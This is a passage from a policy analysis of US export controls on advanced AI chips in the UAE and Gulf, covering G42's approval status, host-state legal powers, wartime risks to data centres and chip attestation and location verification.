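so the probability of detection has to be higher than *G* divided by *L*. To take invented figures, if the gain is $200 million and the loss is $2 billion in future supply, detection must be likelier than 10%. The loss here means the profit the operator would have made from chips it can no longer get. The model assumes that the operator keeps its gain even when caught, which is realistic for rent it has already received.

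The table gives the minimum probability of detection for other invented figures.

| Gain from breaking the promise | Loss of $500 million | Loss of $2 billion | Loss of $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 10% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| $200 million | 40% | 10% | 2% |
| $500 million | 100% | 25% | 5% |

When the gain and the loss are both $500 million, the operator breaks even at worst, so no probability of detection deters it. The gain could well rise, because each new restriction leaves Chinese companies with fewer places to rent chips, which presumably raises what they will pay to rent from those that remain.

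But the loss shrinks as deliveries proceed. Suppose the operator expects five deliveries, each worth $500 million in profit, and could gain $200 million by cheating. After the first delivery, four remain and the threshold is 10%. It rises to 20% after the third delivery and 40% after the fourth. After the fifth, the operator has no more supply to lose.

Operators seldom reach a last delivery, because their chips age and they want the next generation. In October 2026 the business publication EnterpriseAM reported that no rival yet matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips for training, and that AMD's and Qualcomm's chips need the same American approvals. The Emirates also still has many chips to buy. The 35,000 that Washington allowed G42 in November 2025 would fill about 7% of the first gigawatt of the planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, based on the Middle East Institute's figure of about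 500,000 chips per gigawatt. G42 therefore probably stands to lose much more from being cut off than it could gain from any one customer.

But the threat works only if future supply depends on how the operator behaves. Suppose the operator thinks it has an 80% chance of getting the next $2 billion worth of supply if it behaves, and a 30% chance if it cheats and Washington finds out. Getting caught then costs it an expected $1 billion instead of $2 billion, so the threshold doubles to 20%. The threshold rises if Washington seems likely to forgive a breach, or if it might cut off an honest operator for an unrelated reason. According to The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026), President Trump threatened in late November 2026 to tax American companies that build data centres overseas. Such a tax would presumably hit careful and careless operators alike.

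BIS uses future supply as a threat in its November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, under which operators that miss the 90-day deadline for a licence "face future export restrictions". BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with measures including import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a worse status under the EAR. One operator's breach could therefore harm every other operator in the country, which gives the host government a reason to police them all.

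The model treats the operator as a single person, so it misses an important weakness, which is that staff can be bribed. An administrator who takes $1 million to create an unauthorised account keeps the bribe, while his employer bears the $2 billion loss. The model also fits badly when a shell company has deceived the operator, because the operator hasn't chosen to break its promise. The prospect of losing supply then matters only if it makes the operator check its customers more carefully.

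### The approved list of July 2026

The July 2026 rule for the UAE made it easier for a few companies to get future supplies of chips. Under the rule's text in the Federal Register, exporting advanced AI chips to the UAE still requires a licence unless the "ultimate consignee" (the final recipient) and all end users are on an approved list. The eight American companies on the list are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, and their subsidiaries are also covered. The entry for G42 names only one subsidiary, G42 Cloud Technology, and Core42 has its own entry. Akin Gump's *BIS Upgrades the UAE from Country Group D to Country Group A* notes that purchasers and intermediaries need not be on the list. A finance company could therefore buy servers for Core42 to use.

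The requirement that all end users be approved applies to those who receive the hardware, not those who rent it. An Emirati state oil company would need a licence to get its own rack of chips, because the government agencies' approval doesn't extend to state-owned corporations, but it could rent an identical rack from Core42 without a licence. BIS can therefore use the list to limit who holds the chips, but it has to control most of the renting by other means.

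Some of those means are in part 744 of the EAR, which covers forbidden uses and users and still binds approved companies. That part includes the November 2026 restriction on renting to companies headquartered in D:5 countries, so the restriction applies to G42 as much as to an unlisted operator. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) adds that General Prohibition 10 still applies.

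The July rule sets no security standard, inventory requirement, schedule of customer reports or quantity limit for approved companies that receive chips. Eight months earlier, the Commerce Department had attached security and reporting requirements to G42's allowance. The rule is also inconsistent about security equipment. The eight American companies may use a licence exception called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) to import items such as thermal imaging cameras for their data centres. G42 and Core42 don't have that permission, so G42 can import Nvidia's best chips without a licence but might need one for the cameras used to protect them.

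Holland & Knight confirm that in November BIS kept both the licence requirement for the Emirates and the exception for approved companies.

### "Become U.S. companies"

G42 and Core42 are approved only until 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect. In the rule's preamble, BIS says that if the two companies "fail to become U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply to keep their status. BIS doesn't explain what becoming a US company means. In November 2026, EnterpriseAM reported that American export-control experts had never seen such language and did not know whether to take it seriously.

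But the binding text, a note to the approved list, states that the authorisation expires automatically on 6 April "absent subsequent notice by BIS", and it doesn't mention becoming American. On a literal reading, G42 could move its headquarters to Texas and still lose its approval if BIS did nothing. American companies have to be on the list too, so nationality alone wouldn't secure licence-free chips.

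EnterpriseAM suggests several things the demand could mean, each of which would have a different effect on whether G42 keeps its promises:

- G42 could incorporate in an American state. It would then be a "US person" under the EAR, which would extend the ban on supporting weapons and military-intelligence work to G42 itself. Its owners and its data centres could remain Emirati.
- It could sell a majority stake to an American company. This would change who appoints the managers and who loses money if Washington cuts off supply. Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held exploratory talks about such a sale.
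- It could put its most sensitive operations under American control with a separate board. This would leave the rest of G42 outside the arrangement, including any customer-facing business that its owners kept.

Each of these would make G42's "sovereign" cloud services harder to sell, because American investigators with a warrant can require an American company to hand over data it holds anywhere in the world. The political scientist Andrew Leber told EnterpriseAM that becoming American would "fatally compromise" this part of G42's business. G42 said only that it already had substantial ties to the United States, would comply with all requirements and kept its options under review.

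In Qatar, Washington has found a simpler way to get American control, which is to send many of the chips to data centres that American companies own. The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) reports that the US approved 300,000 chips for Qatar in November, and that up to 200,000 of them will go to these data centres. An American owner risks more than future shipments, because US prosecutors can reach its executives and assets at home. The remaining chips go to QAI, a Qatari state company, so the threat of losing future supply will still matter there.

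G42's alternative is to apply for renewal. Under the July rule, the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to consult the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser and decide the request. BIS then has five days to tell the applicant. To be sure of an answer by 6 April, G42 would have to apply by about 2 March. The Departments of Defense and Energy, which reviewed applications under the abolished Data Center VEU programme, have no stated role.

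The political economist June Park told EnterpriseAM that Abu Dhabi would more likely try to keep its present status than restructure the companies. If so, the renewal criteria matter a good deal for compliance. BIS says it will consider an applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record" when a company asks to use the STA exception, but it doesn't repeat this test for companies that want only licence-free chips.

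EnterpriseAM gives three possible reasons for the deadline. The US government may want a chance to withdraw if chips or technology reach China, something to trade for Emirati investment, or a stake in G42 like the one it took in the chipmaker Intel. Only the first reason would give G42 a strong incentive to keep restricted users out. Under the other two, whether G42 keeps its approval could depend on how much money or equity it offers rather than on its compliance record.

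The deadline also gives G42 a reason to import as many chips as it can before April, since the rule sets no cap on quantity. Nvidia's production and the time it takes to build data centres will limit how many G42 can import, but BIS can no longer withhold the chips that arrive early.

### What happens to the old licence conditions

Microsoft and G42 received many chips before July 2026 under licences with conditions. Those conditions may have lapsed under a paragraph of the EAR.

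According to BIS's section on licences, exporters and foreign buyers are "no longer bound by" licence conditions once the goods can be exported without a licence. Since 10 July 2026, Microsoft, G42 and Core42 have been able to receive advanced AI chips in the Emirates without one. On a plain reading, the conditions on their earlier chips ended that day. Conditions on Validated End Users lapse in the same way, and BIS's *SNAP-R FAQs* confirms that this includes those on the "ongoing use" of goods already delivered. The November 2026 rule amended ten parts of the EAR, but not the part that contains this provision.

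This conclusion is tentative because the licences are confidential, and BIS may have obtained some of the same promises through separate agreements, which the paragraph wouldn't end. It wouldn't end private contracts either, so G42 would still owe Microsoft whatever it promised in 2024. Companies also remain liable for anything they did wrong while the conditions applied. However, Crowell & Moring's *BIS Eases Export Controls on the UAE* (2026) advises companies with existing licences for the Emirates to check whether they can restructure their shipments under the new rule, which suggests that lawyers expect at least some of the old burdens to end.

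The reported 2024 licence excluded anyone working for an organisation headquartered in China, however little computing power they used. If its conditions did lapse, Microsoft could rent 500 H100s in Abu Dhabi to a Chinese retailer without a licence under the November 2026 rule, provided its other restricted customers didn't take the total over the threshold and no other prohibition applied. Microsoft might still refuse such customers, but that would be its own decision or that of G42's contract partner, and BIS couldn't punish Microsoft for breaking a condition that no longer existed.

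Chips that G42 receives between July 2026 and April 2027 have no licence conditions, but they remain subject to the EAR, so G42 would need permission to sell them to an unlisted Emirati company. If its approval expires in April, later shipments will need licences again, and BIS can attach new conditions to those licences. The EAR paragraph doesn't revive the old conditions on chips that arrived earlier. But BIS could refuse any new licence unless G42 promised to apply the same controls to every chip it had. BIS could therefore recover the lost conditions for as long as G42 wanted more chips.

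### Core42's promise and the critics

Al Kaissi's promise that Core42 will keep its controls is a statement of intent, and nobody could take Core42 to court for breaking it unless the same duty also appears in a contract or licence. He made the promise at a security conference and repeated it on social media, according to The National's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026).

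Core42 does have reasons to keep its word. It has already paid to design the Regulated Technology Environment and build at least some of it, so abandoning it would save only the cost of finishing and running it. A scandal in the months before April could also ruin its application for renewal. Morgan Lewis expects that the compliance systems some Emirati companies have built will influence what Washington demands of others in the region. That would ease the problem G42's executive described to CSIS, because competitors would have to bear similar costs.

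Critics doubt that Washington is rewarding good security. In the July rule, BIS said it intended to "favorably review" applications to send semiconductors and servers to MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm, although MGX is not on the approved list and still needs licences. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a news report, notes that MGX had paid for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency issued by the Trump family's company. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, attacked the rule and called on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about it. Crowell & Moring also connect the Emirates' access to chips with their commitment to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure, a more ordinary financial link.

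These links weaken Core42's incentive to maintain its controls, though they don't show that it will relax them. If Emirati officials believe that investment and personal ties secure the chips, they have less reason to fear that a screening failure would stop the supply. The UAE also has some leverage. EnterpriseAM points to the country's large holdings in American AI companies and to the influence of Microsoft and Silver Lake, which would both suffer if G42 lost its chips. The US government might therefore hesitate to impose the full penalty even after a serious breach.

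A change in Congress could make the threat more credible. Democrats take control in January 2027, and before the election their lawmakers promised to investigate whether the Trump family's cryptocurrency deal influenced chip approvals. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM that he found a complete reversal hard to imagine because American cloud companies and the Gulf now depend on each other. Park expects the uncertainty over G42's status to last as long as Washington sees "commercial interest without evidence of risk". An investigation could produce evidence of risk. ECRA lets the responsible congressional committees request licensing records that BIS keeps from the public, so lawmakers could learn before April which conditions G42 accepted and whether it met them.

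## What power does the host state keep?

International law separates a state's power to make rules about conduct abroad from its power to enforce them there. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. Congress can apply export law to a server in Abu Dhabi, but American officials, including those from BIS, need the Emirates' consent to enter the data centre and count the chips. If congressional committees obtain G42's licensing records, they will learn what the company promised, but they can't send an inspector to check whether it kept its word.

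BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities to monitor trade in sensitive goods, according to the July 2026 rule in the Federal Register. June Park told EnterpriseAM that it isn't clear whether Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, has a similar arrangement.

### Entering the building

Emirati police don't need permission from abroad to act. The law firm Horizons & Co's *Federal Law No. 38/2022 on Criminal Procedure* explains that prosecutors may trace, locate and freeze assets they suspect are connected with a crime, which could presumably include a rack of servers. As in most countries, the state can also question staff and demand records. Regulators can make access for the authorities a condition of a company's licence. In 2018, Ranking Digital Rights' *Key findings* reported that the telecoms company Etisalat's operating licence required it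 to install equipment that gave the authorities access to its network. Etisalat, now called e&, held a stake in Khazna as of 2021, but this doesn't show that Khazna's data centres contain such equipment.

Suppose the police arrive at a G42 site with an order for a customer's files. G42's agreement with Microsoft may require it to refuse, but the administrator on duty could go to prison for refusing, and the contract would be no defence. If G42 complied, Microsoft would have a claim against G42, not the police, and that claim might be weak. In *Ralli Brothers* (1920), an English court declined to enforce a promise to do something illegal in the country where it had to be done. If English law governs the agreement, a London tribunal might excuse G42 for the same reason.

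The police would certainly get the hardware. Whether they could read the data on it depends on whether the data is encrypted and who holds the keys. Microsoft's staff in Seattle could close accounts or delete keys remotely, but they couldn't protect a colleague in Abu Dhabi who knew a password.

An operator could try to challenge the order in court. Freedom House's *United Arab Emirates*, part of a yearly survey of internet freedom, reports that all executive, legislative and judicial authority ultimately rests with the seven hereditary rulers. An earlier edition found that the judiciary had no independence. The English-language courts in the Abu Dhabi and Dubai financial free zones have foreign judges and are much better regarded, but they don't hear criminal cases.

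American export law has also become a weaker obstacle to a seizure. Before July 2026, an Emirati ministry that took Microsoft's servers would have broken the licence requirement for advanced AI chips. It probably wouldn't now, because Emirati government agencies can receive those chips without a licence.

### When the state controls the operator

A state that controls the operator may not need the police to obtain customer records. Sheikh Tahnoon could ask for G42's records as its chairman instead of ordering their release as national security adviser. Staff would have little reason to ask which role he was acting in, and an informal request might leave no record for an auditor to find.

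State control also affects whether a company can be sued in American courts. Under the US Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, those courts can't hear a claim against a foreign state unless an exception applies. A company shares this immunity if it is an organ of the state or if the state directly owns most of its shares. So it matters whether G42 belongs to Tahnoon's private firm or to the Emirati government. If the firm is truly private, G42 probably has no immunity.

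Even a state-owned operator would struggle to invoke immunity in a lawsuit over cloud services, because American and British immunity laws both make exceptions for commercial activity. Both also make exceptions for disputes that a state has agreed to arbitrate, and G42 has reportedly agreed to arbitrate in London.

Immunity protects a state much more when its police act. In *Saudi Arabia v. Nelson* (1993), an American who had worked at a Saudi state hospital said he was detained and tortured after reporting safety hazards there. The US Supreme Court ruled that he couldn't sue, because using the police is a sovereign act even if the dispute began over a job. A data-centre technician jailed for withholding a password would face the same obstacle in an American court.

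A claimant that wins still has to collect the money. Emirati law protects public property from creditors, and courts elsewhere generally let creditors seize a foreign state's property only if the state uses it commercially. G42 is more exposed because it has business assets abroad. EnterpriseAM reports that Core42 is expanding a site in New York from 18 to 60 megawatts and has leased another 20 megawatts in Minneapolis. An American creditor could pursue these assets without going through an Emirati court.

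### Conflicts between the host's law and American conditions

Host law can also cause trouble without a seizure, if it forbids the operator to do what the United States requires.

The host state's discrimination law could limit nationality rules. Freedom House quotes a 2015 Emirati law that bans discrimination by "religion, caste, doctrine, race, color, or ethnic origin", but not by nationality. The UAE replaced that law in 2023 but kept much the same grounds. An Emirati operator can therefore probably turn away a customer with a Chinese passport, but it would have a weaker legal case for singling out people with Chinese names whatever their citizenship. The UAE's labour law is stricter and forbids discrimination by national origin in employment, which is hard to reconcile with G42's reported refusal to let Chinese nationals work at its sites. Saudi Arabia has no comprehensive anti-discrimination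 statute, so a nationality rule at KAUST would face few legal obstacles.

The conflict is greater in Britain, where the Equality Act 2010 treats nationality as part of race and covers services as well as jobs. The Act permits some discrimination that British law requires, but an American licence condition would not qualify. Australian defence companies had a similar problem with ITAR and asked state tribunals for exemptions. BIS's headquarters test causes less difficulty because it applies to companies rather than individuals.

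Data-protection law can limit what an operator tells the US government about its users. The UAE's 2021 law restricts sending personal data abroad unless the destination protects it adequately or an exception applies, such as the person's consent. Companies in Dubai's financial free zone follow a separate law that requires them to check that a foreign authority's request is valid and proportionate. Saudi Arabia's data-protection law allows transfers only if they don't harm national security or the kingdom's vital interests, and limits them to the minimum data needed. The UAE's penal code also punishes people who disclose secrets they learn through their work.

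These laws probably wouldn't stop routine reporting. A list of corporate customers and the chips each one used contains little personal data, and an operator can ask individual users for consent when they open an account. But a government ministry that rents computing power may well refuse, and a host would most want to keep that ministry's logs from a foreign agency. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a foreign agency's demand for personal data also isn't enforceable in itself unless an international agreement supports it.

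Some governments go further and forbid companies to obey foreign sanctions. The EU's blocking statute of 1996, for example, covers EU residents and companies incorporated in the EU. It applies only to the American laws listed in its annex, which concern Cuba and Iran. The EAR's chip rules aren't on the list, so a German operator could refuse a Chinese company without breaking the statute. An Iranian customer might have a case if the operator refused it to comply with the listed sanctions. In *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that a company can end an Iranian client's contract without giving a reason. But if the evidence suggests that the company was obeying the listed sanctions, it has to prove otherwise.

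Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia appears to have a general statute of this kind. China's 2021 law against foreign sanctions could still matter to a Gulf operator, because it lets Chinese companies go to Chinese courts to sue anyone who helps carry out discriminatory foreign measures against them. An operator with no assets in China risks little from such a judgment. Tahnoon's wider group of companies has Chinese investments, so he may have more to lose than G42.

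The larger risk in the Gulf is that these laws can change quickly. If relations with Washington worsened, an Emirati decree could forbid G42 to hand over its logs, and G42 would then have to break either Emirati law or its promises to the United States.

### What the host complains about

Emirati officials told CSIS in late 2024 that they accepted the security reasons for American chip controls but objected to how Washington applied the controls. One official resented that the UAE was "grouped with our crazy neighbors" in country group D:4, which included Yemen. The official pointed to the UAE's work with the US on space and its 2009 agreement on civil nuclear power. BIS addressed this complaint in July 2026 by moving the UAE to group A:5.

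Another complaint was that the rules kept changing. An official said the UAE hesitated to cut more ties with China until Washington explained what would earn it a better classification. The January 2025 quotas that BIS never enforced probably added to the uncertainty. The UAE now has a standing place in the regulations, whereas Park describes Saudi Arabia's chip licence as revocable by Washington for a specific product or user. The UAE's arrangement isn't permanent either, given G42's April deadline.

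Hosts also worry that an American company could switch off a service they depend on. In March 2025 the Department of Government Enablement – Abu Dhabi (2025) announced a "sovereign cloud" with Microsoft and Core42, designed to handle more than 11 million digital interactions a day between government bodies, residents and businesses. Core42 supplies the controls over the data, but the system runs on Microsoft's Azure. Those controls may stop Microsoft from reading a file, but they wouldn't keep the service running if the US government ordered Microsoft to withdraw it. The worry is plausible, given how quickly Anthropic cut off its customers after the US government's order of June 2026.

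Owning chips gives a host more protection than renting a service, because the hardware keeps working after a dispute. Core42 representatives told CSIS that they wanted to "abstract the silicon away", so that customers could use chips from several makers without having to care which. This protects Core42 if one supplier fails to deliver. It gives much less protection against the US government, because G42's alternatives to Nvidia include Cerebras and Qualcomm, whose chips are also subject to US export controls.

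Chinese companies have used the same fear to sell their own equipment. According to CSIS, Huawei and Chinese officials presented the slow American approvals as proof that the United States was an unreliable partner. The more readily Washington threatens to cut off future supply to enforce a host's promises, the more the host gains by finding another supplier. For now the alternatives are poor, and a senior Microsoft executive told CSIS that the UAE might soon find it too hard to switch back to Huawei anyway. CSIS doubted this because big AI companies already work across several providers.

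### Could a host give up its power?

A host could promise to leave a foreign data centre alone, much as it leaves an embassy alone. Estonia has kept copies of important government databases in Luxembourg since 2019, and Luxembourg's officials can't enter that data centre without Estonian approval. Saudi Arabia proposed something broader in April 2025. As CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) describes it, the draft Global AI Hub Law would create three kinds of "data embassy":

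- A private hub would serve one foreign government, under that government's law, and its staff would have immunities similar to diplomats'.
- An extended hub would let an outside operator run a site under the law of a foreign country that had an agreement with Saudi Arabia.
- A virtual hub would belong to a Saudi-registered provider, but courts in the customers' home country could issue binding orders about their data.

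An American cloud company in an extended hub would face fewer of the conflicts described above. But the Saudi Council of Ministers could end these arrangements to protect national security, and officials could intervene in a virtual hub if they thought its activity threatened national interests. The protection would therefore be weakest in a serious dispute, when a foreign company would need it most. Saudi Arabia doesn't appear to have adopted the law.

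Gulf governments want the same arrangement from other countries. Jesse Marks, who runs an advisory firm, told EnterpriseAM that the Emirates had led discussions about placing their own servers in embassies abroad. He called it "a big ask" because the host country would have to accept on its territory sensitive computing that it couldn't see.

### What American ownership changes

The US government can avoid some of these problems by sending chips to American companies instead of local ones. How much this helps depends partly on who owns the data centre. Khazna built the data centres that house Microsoft's chips in the Emirates, so Microsoft rents from companies close to the state.

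| What could happen | State-linked company owns the chips | US company owns the chips in a rented building | US company owns the chips and the building |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state official gives orders as the operator's chairman | Possible | Unlikely, though he may control the landlord | Unlikely |
| The landlord locks the doors or cuts the power | No separate landlord may exist | Possible | Not possible, but the state may control the electricity grid |
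| A US court orders the operator to produce its records | Only if the operator has enough business in the US | Possible | Possible |
| Police search the site, seize servers or detain staff | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| A foreign army attacks the site | Possible | Possible | Possible |

If G42 became a US company, its data centres would still stand on Emirati land, and the last two rows would not change.

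American companies often comply when a host state presses them. Meta's *Content Restrictions Case studies* reports that in August 2026 a Saudi regulator cited a prosecutor's order against 183 Facebook and Instagram accounts, pages and profiles, some of which carried political satire or news reporting. Meta risked criminal liability and fines if it refused. It removed 92 of the 183 for breaking its own rules and hid the other 91 from users in Saudi Arabia. In ALQST's *Meta blocks human rights accounts from reaching audiences* (2026), human rights groups reported similar restrictions in the UAE.

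A company with a data centre in the country has more to lose than Meta did in that case, since the state can reach its building and equipment. But an American operator would probably resist a demand to give a restricted person access to chips more strongly than a request to hide satire. Knowingly giving that access can break American law, which hiding a post doesn't, and the company's executives could go to prison for it at home.

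### Protecting the site in wartime

The United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Israel and the Gulf states. In early March, drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE, and another damaged a site in Bahrain by striking nearby. Fortune (2026) identifies the drones as Iranian. AWS said the strikes had damaged the buildings and cut their power, and that water used to fight the fires had caused further damage, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026). Several Emirati banks had outages at the same time, though it wasn't clear at first whether the strikes had caused them.

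AWS initially expected to need at least a day to restore power and connections fully, but it was still repairing the damage six months later. Cloud companies divide a region into "availability zones", separate groups of data centres, so that one can fail without stopping the others. Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026) reports that the damage in Bahrain spread across several zones and was more than the system could withstand. Most Bahraini customers had moved their work elsewhere before a second zone failed in April. In September, AWS said it couldn't restore data held only in one of its three Emirati zones.

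Iran chose these targets deliberately. Its Revolutionary Guards said they had hit the Bahrain site because it provided intelligence to the American military, EnterpriseAM reports. They later named 18 technology companies, including G42 and Nvidia, as legitimate targets. Iran also threatened Stargate UAE, the one-gigawatt cluster planned with OpenAI in Abu Dhabi, if the United States attacked Iranian power plants, according to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026). Commercial data centres are large, fairly fragile and without air defences of their own, according to the researcher Dennis Murphy, quoted in Small Wars Journal (2026).

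The operator can hire guards and screen its staff, but it relies on the host's armed forces to stop a missile, so military protection is part of what the United States gets from the UAE in return for chips. According to a Wall Street Journal article in the Hindustan Times, the Emirates intercepted hundreds of missiles and carried out dozens of airstrikes on Iran, which helped them win easier access to chips in July. Their alliance with the United States also made their data centres more attractive targets.

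An attack could also make access restrictions harder to enforce. Firefighters and salvage crews have to enter a secured building quickly, and people might assume a stolen server was destroyed until someone inventories the wreckage. If customers move their work to a region in another country, the operator may have agreed to different rules there about whom it admits.

It isn't clear who will pay to protect the data centres. Security consultants cited by EnterpriseAM say fences, gatehouses and vehicle barriers cost $5 million to $20 million per site, and none of these would stop a drone. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* reports that Emirati officials are considering underground data centres and drone defences, and that OpenAI had not signed a lease at the Abu Dhabi campus by September. Park thinks it is reasonable to ask whether a site's exposure to attack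 should affect its access to chips.

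## What can technical controls prove about location and users?

Some technical controls work over a network, so they could help when the host state keeps American inspectors out of a data centre, or when a missile strike leaves it unclear which servers survived. Nvidia can check from California that a chip in Abu Dhabi is genuine and, increasingly, that it is roughly where it should be. It is much harder to find out who is using the chip, and for whom.

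### Accounts, addresses and logs

A login check, even one with as many steps as KAUST's, shows only that someone has the credentials for an approved account. The operator still has to trust its administrators and trust users not to let anyone else in. A fingerprint reader would make an account harder to lend, but it wouldn't show who pays the person at the keyboard.

An operator can also refuse connections from internet addresses in D:5 countries, but a customer can get around this with a VPN, because the operator then sees only the VPN server's address. The commercial databases that operators use to match addresses with countries also contain mistakes. Blocking addresses costs little and stops people who aren't trying to hide their location, but an address in Dubai is weak evidence that the customer is there.

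Activity logs, such as those a job scheduler keeps, are most useful for investigating past use. If investigators learn that an account belonged to a shell company, they can use the log to work out how much computing it used. However, they have to trust whoever keeps the log, usually the operator. An operator could immediately send a copy of each entry to an outside body so that nobody could later change the record without detection, but this wouldn't correct an entry that was false from the start. G42's planned tracking would produce far more detailed logs, but they would still identify customers by the names G42 had on file.

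Some operators keep controlled chips in a separate cluster with its own network, accounts and storage. This leaves fewer people and connections to watch and makes it harder for an intruder in the ordinary cloud to reach the controlled chips, but it doesn't detect anything by itself. The operator must still trust the engineers who configure the cluster, and an approved user can still pass the results to others. The strictest version is an "air gap", meaning no internet connection at all, which also prevents anyone from checking the chips remotely.

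### How a chip proves its identity

Attestation is a chip's cryptographic proof of its identity. The manufacturer stores a secret key inside each chip and keeps a matching public key. To check a chip, a verifier sends it a random number, which the chip signs with its secret key. The verifier then checks the signature with the public key. Because the number is new each time, nobody can reuse an old reply.

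The chip can also sign measurements of its firmware, the low-level software that controls it. Nvidia described such a system in May 2026, when it released Fleet Intelligence, a free service for monitoring large groups of chips. Daily or on demand, Nvidia's servers compare each chip's signed measurements with reference values and return a pass or a fail.

A signature from the chip is much better evidence than a serial number on a sticker. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment in which prosecutors accuse three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of staging non-working replicas with serial-number stickers for an inspection. A replica without the real chip couldn't have produced a valid signature.

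The verifier has to trust Nvidia, which issues the keys, and has to trust the hardware to keep each key secret from the chip's owner. Keeping the key secret is hard because the owner has the chip and can take it apart. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists protecting keys from owners as an open research question. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says the H100 appears to have some protection against reinstalling old firmware, but it is probably not secure enough.

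Attestation alone doesn't show where a chip is. A genuine H100 produces an equally valid signature in Abu Dhabi and in Shenzhen.

### Timing a chip's reply

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, recommends locating a chip by timing how long it takes to reply to servers at known places, rather than by GPS. Timing is accurate only to between 10 and 1,000 km, but it is much harder to fake. GPS can be accurate to about 3 metres, but its signals may not reach the inside of a data centre, and someone can fake them with about $200 of equipment.

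A separate technical outline with the same title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, explains how this could work. Slightly simplified, the steps are:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key, as for attestation.
2. Somebody the verifier trusts sets up "landmark" servers at known places and measures how long signals take to travel between them.
3. A landmark server sends a message to the chip and starts a clock.
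4. The chip replies, using its key to prove that the reply comes from that chip and not from a stand-in nearby.
5. The server stops the clock. It repeats the measurement, typically 20 times, and keeps the shortest time, because congestion can only slow a reply down.
6. Several servers convert their shortest times into distances and work out the region in which the chip must be.
7. The servers repeat the whole check over hours or days, and flag the chip only if the suspicious readings persist.

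Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond (ms). If a server in Abu Dhabi gets a reply after 3 ms, the signal has had time to cover at most 600 km there and back, so the chip is no more than 300 km away. For a round trip of *t* milliseconds, the greatest possible distance in kilometres is

*d* = 200 × *t* ÷ 2 = 100 × *t*.

A chip in Beijing could not reply to a signal from Abu Dhabi within 3 ms over any connection. The cities are about 6,000 km apart, so the round trip is about 12,000 km, which takes at least 60 ms in fibre. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, it would take 40 ms.

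The table shows what a server in Abu Dhabi could conclude from a single measurement.

| Shortest round trip | Chip is within | Restricted places still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | None |
| 3 ms | 300 km | Part of Iran's southern coast |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | Much of Iran, and southern Iraq |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | Western China as well |
| 60 ms | 6,000 km | Beijing as well |

To rule out all of China, the chip must reply to a server in Abu Dhabi within about 24 ms, because China's western border is about 2,400 km away. A chip in a working data centre in the Emirates should manage that easily. Ruling out Iran is harder, because its mainland is less than 250 km from the city. A second server further south would help, because the chip would have to be within range of both.

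Real replies take longer than the theoretical minimum because cables don't run in straight lines, and routers and the chip's own calculations add time. These delays make the chip look farther away than it is, which weakens the proof of its location, but they can't make a chip in Beijing look close.

The outline proposes using measured delays between landmark servers to get tighter estimates. It sets the distance limit so that about 95% of the measured pairs fall within it. This makes the estimate more precise than the speed-of-light calculation but no longer certain, since about 5% of the pairs are farther apart than the limit allows. In published tests cited in the outline, researchers located machines to within about 100 km in Europe with 80 landmark servers, and about as precisely in the United States with 450. Neither test shows how well the method would work in the Gulf.

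### Weaknesses and costs

Supporters and technical researchers disagree somewhat about tampering. Interference that adds delay would only enlarge the area in which the chip might be, and so attract attention. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* makes this claim about all interference, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that someone with unusually fast private links could also shorten the delay and make a chip appear to be somewhere else. The speed of light still limits this, so it matters more near a border than between Beijing and Abu Dhabi. An adversary who extracted a chip's key or took over a landmark server could do far more, because the location calculation depends on the right chip replying and the server reporting the correct time.

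The method also can't locate a chip that is switched off or in a shipping crate. A missing reply might mean that a chip was stolen or that it broke. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would replace 45 a year for ordinary reasons. A smuggler might pass off a few dozen missing chips as ordinary replacements, but not several thousand.

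False alarms are a practical problem when many chips are checked. If one check in a thousand wrongly showed that a chip had moved, checking 100,000 chips daily would produce about 100 false alarms a day. Repeating the check would remove many of them, though a network fault could cause false alarms for every chip in a building at once.

The cost looks modest. Avellar and Grunewald estimate less than $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. Spread over 100,000 chips, the servers would cost $25 to $125 per chip each year. They attribute these figures to the 2024 IAPS paper, but its summary gives a lower estimate of less than $1 million to set up a system and maintain it for several years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a software version as feasible in the near term but states that strongly tamper-resistant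 hardware still needs research.

### Nvidia's own software

Researchers have built a rudimentary version of delay-based location verification for the H100. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* also reports a successful demonstration on that chip. Nvidia then developed its own version. The Decoder, citing Reuters, reported that the software works out which country a chip is in by timing communication with Nvidia's servers. Wccftech reported that installing it was optional at first.

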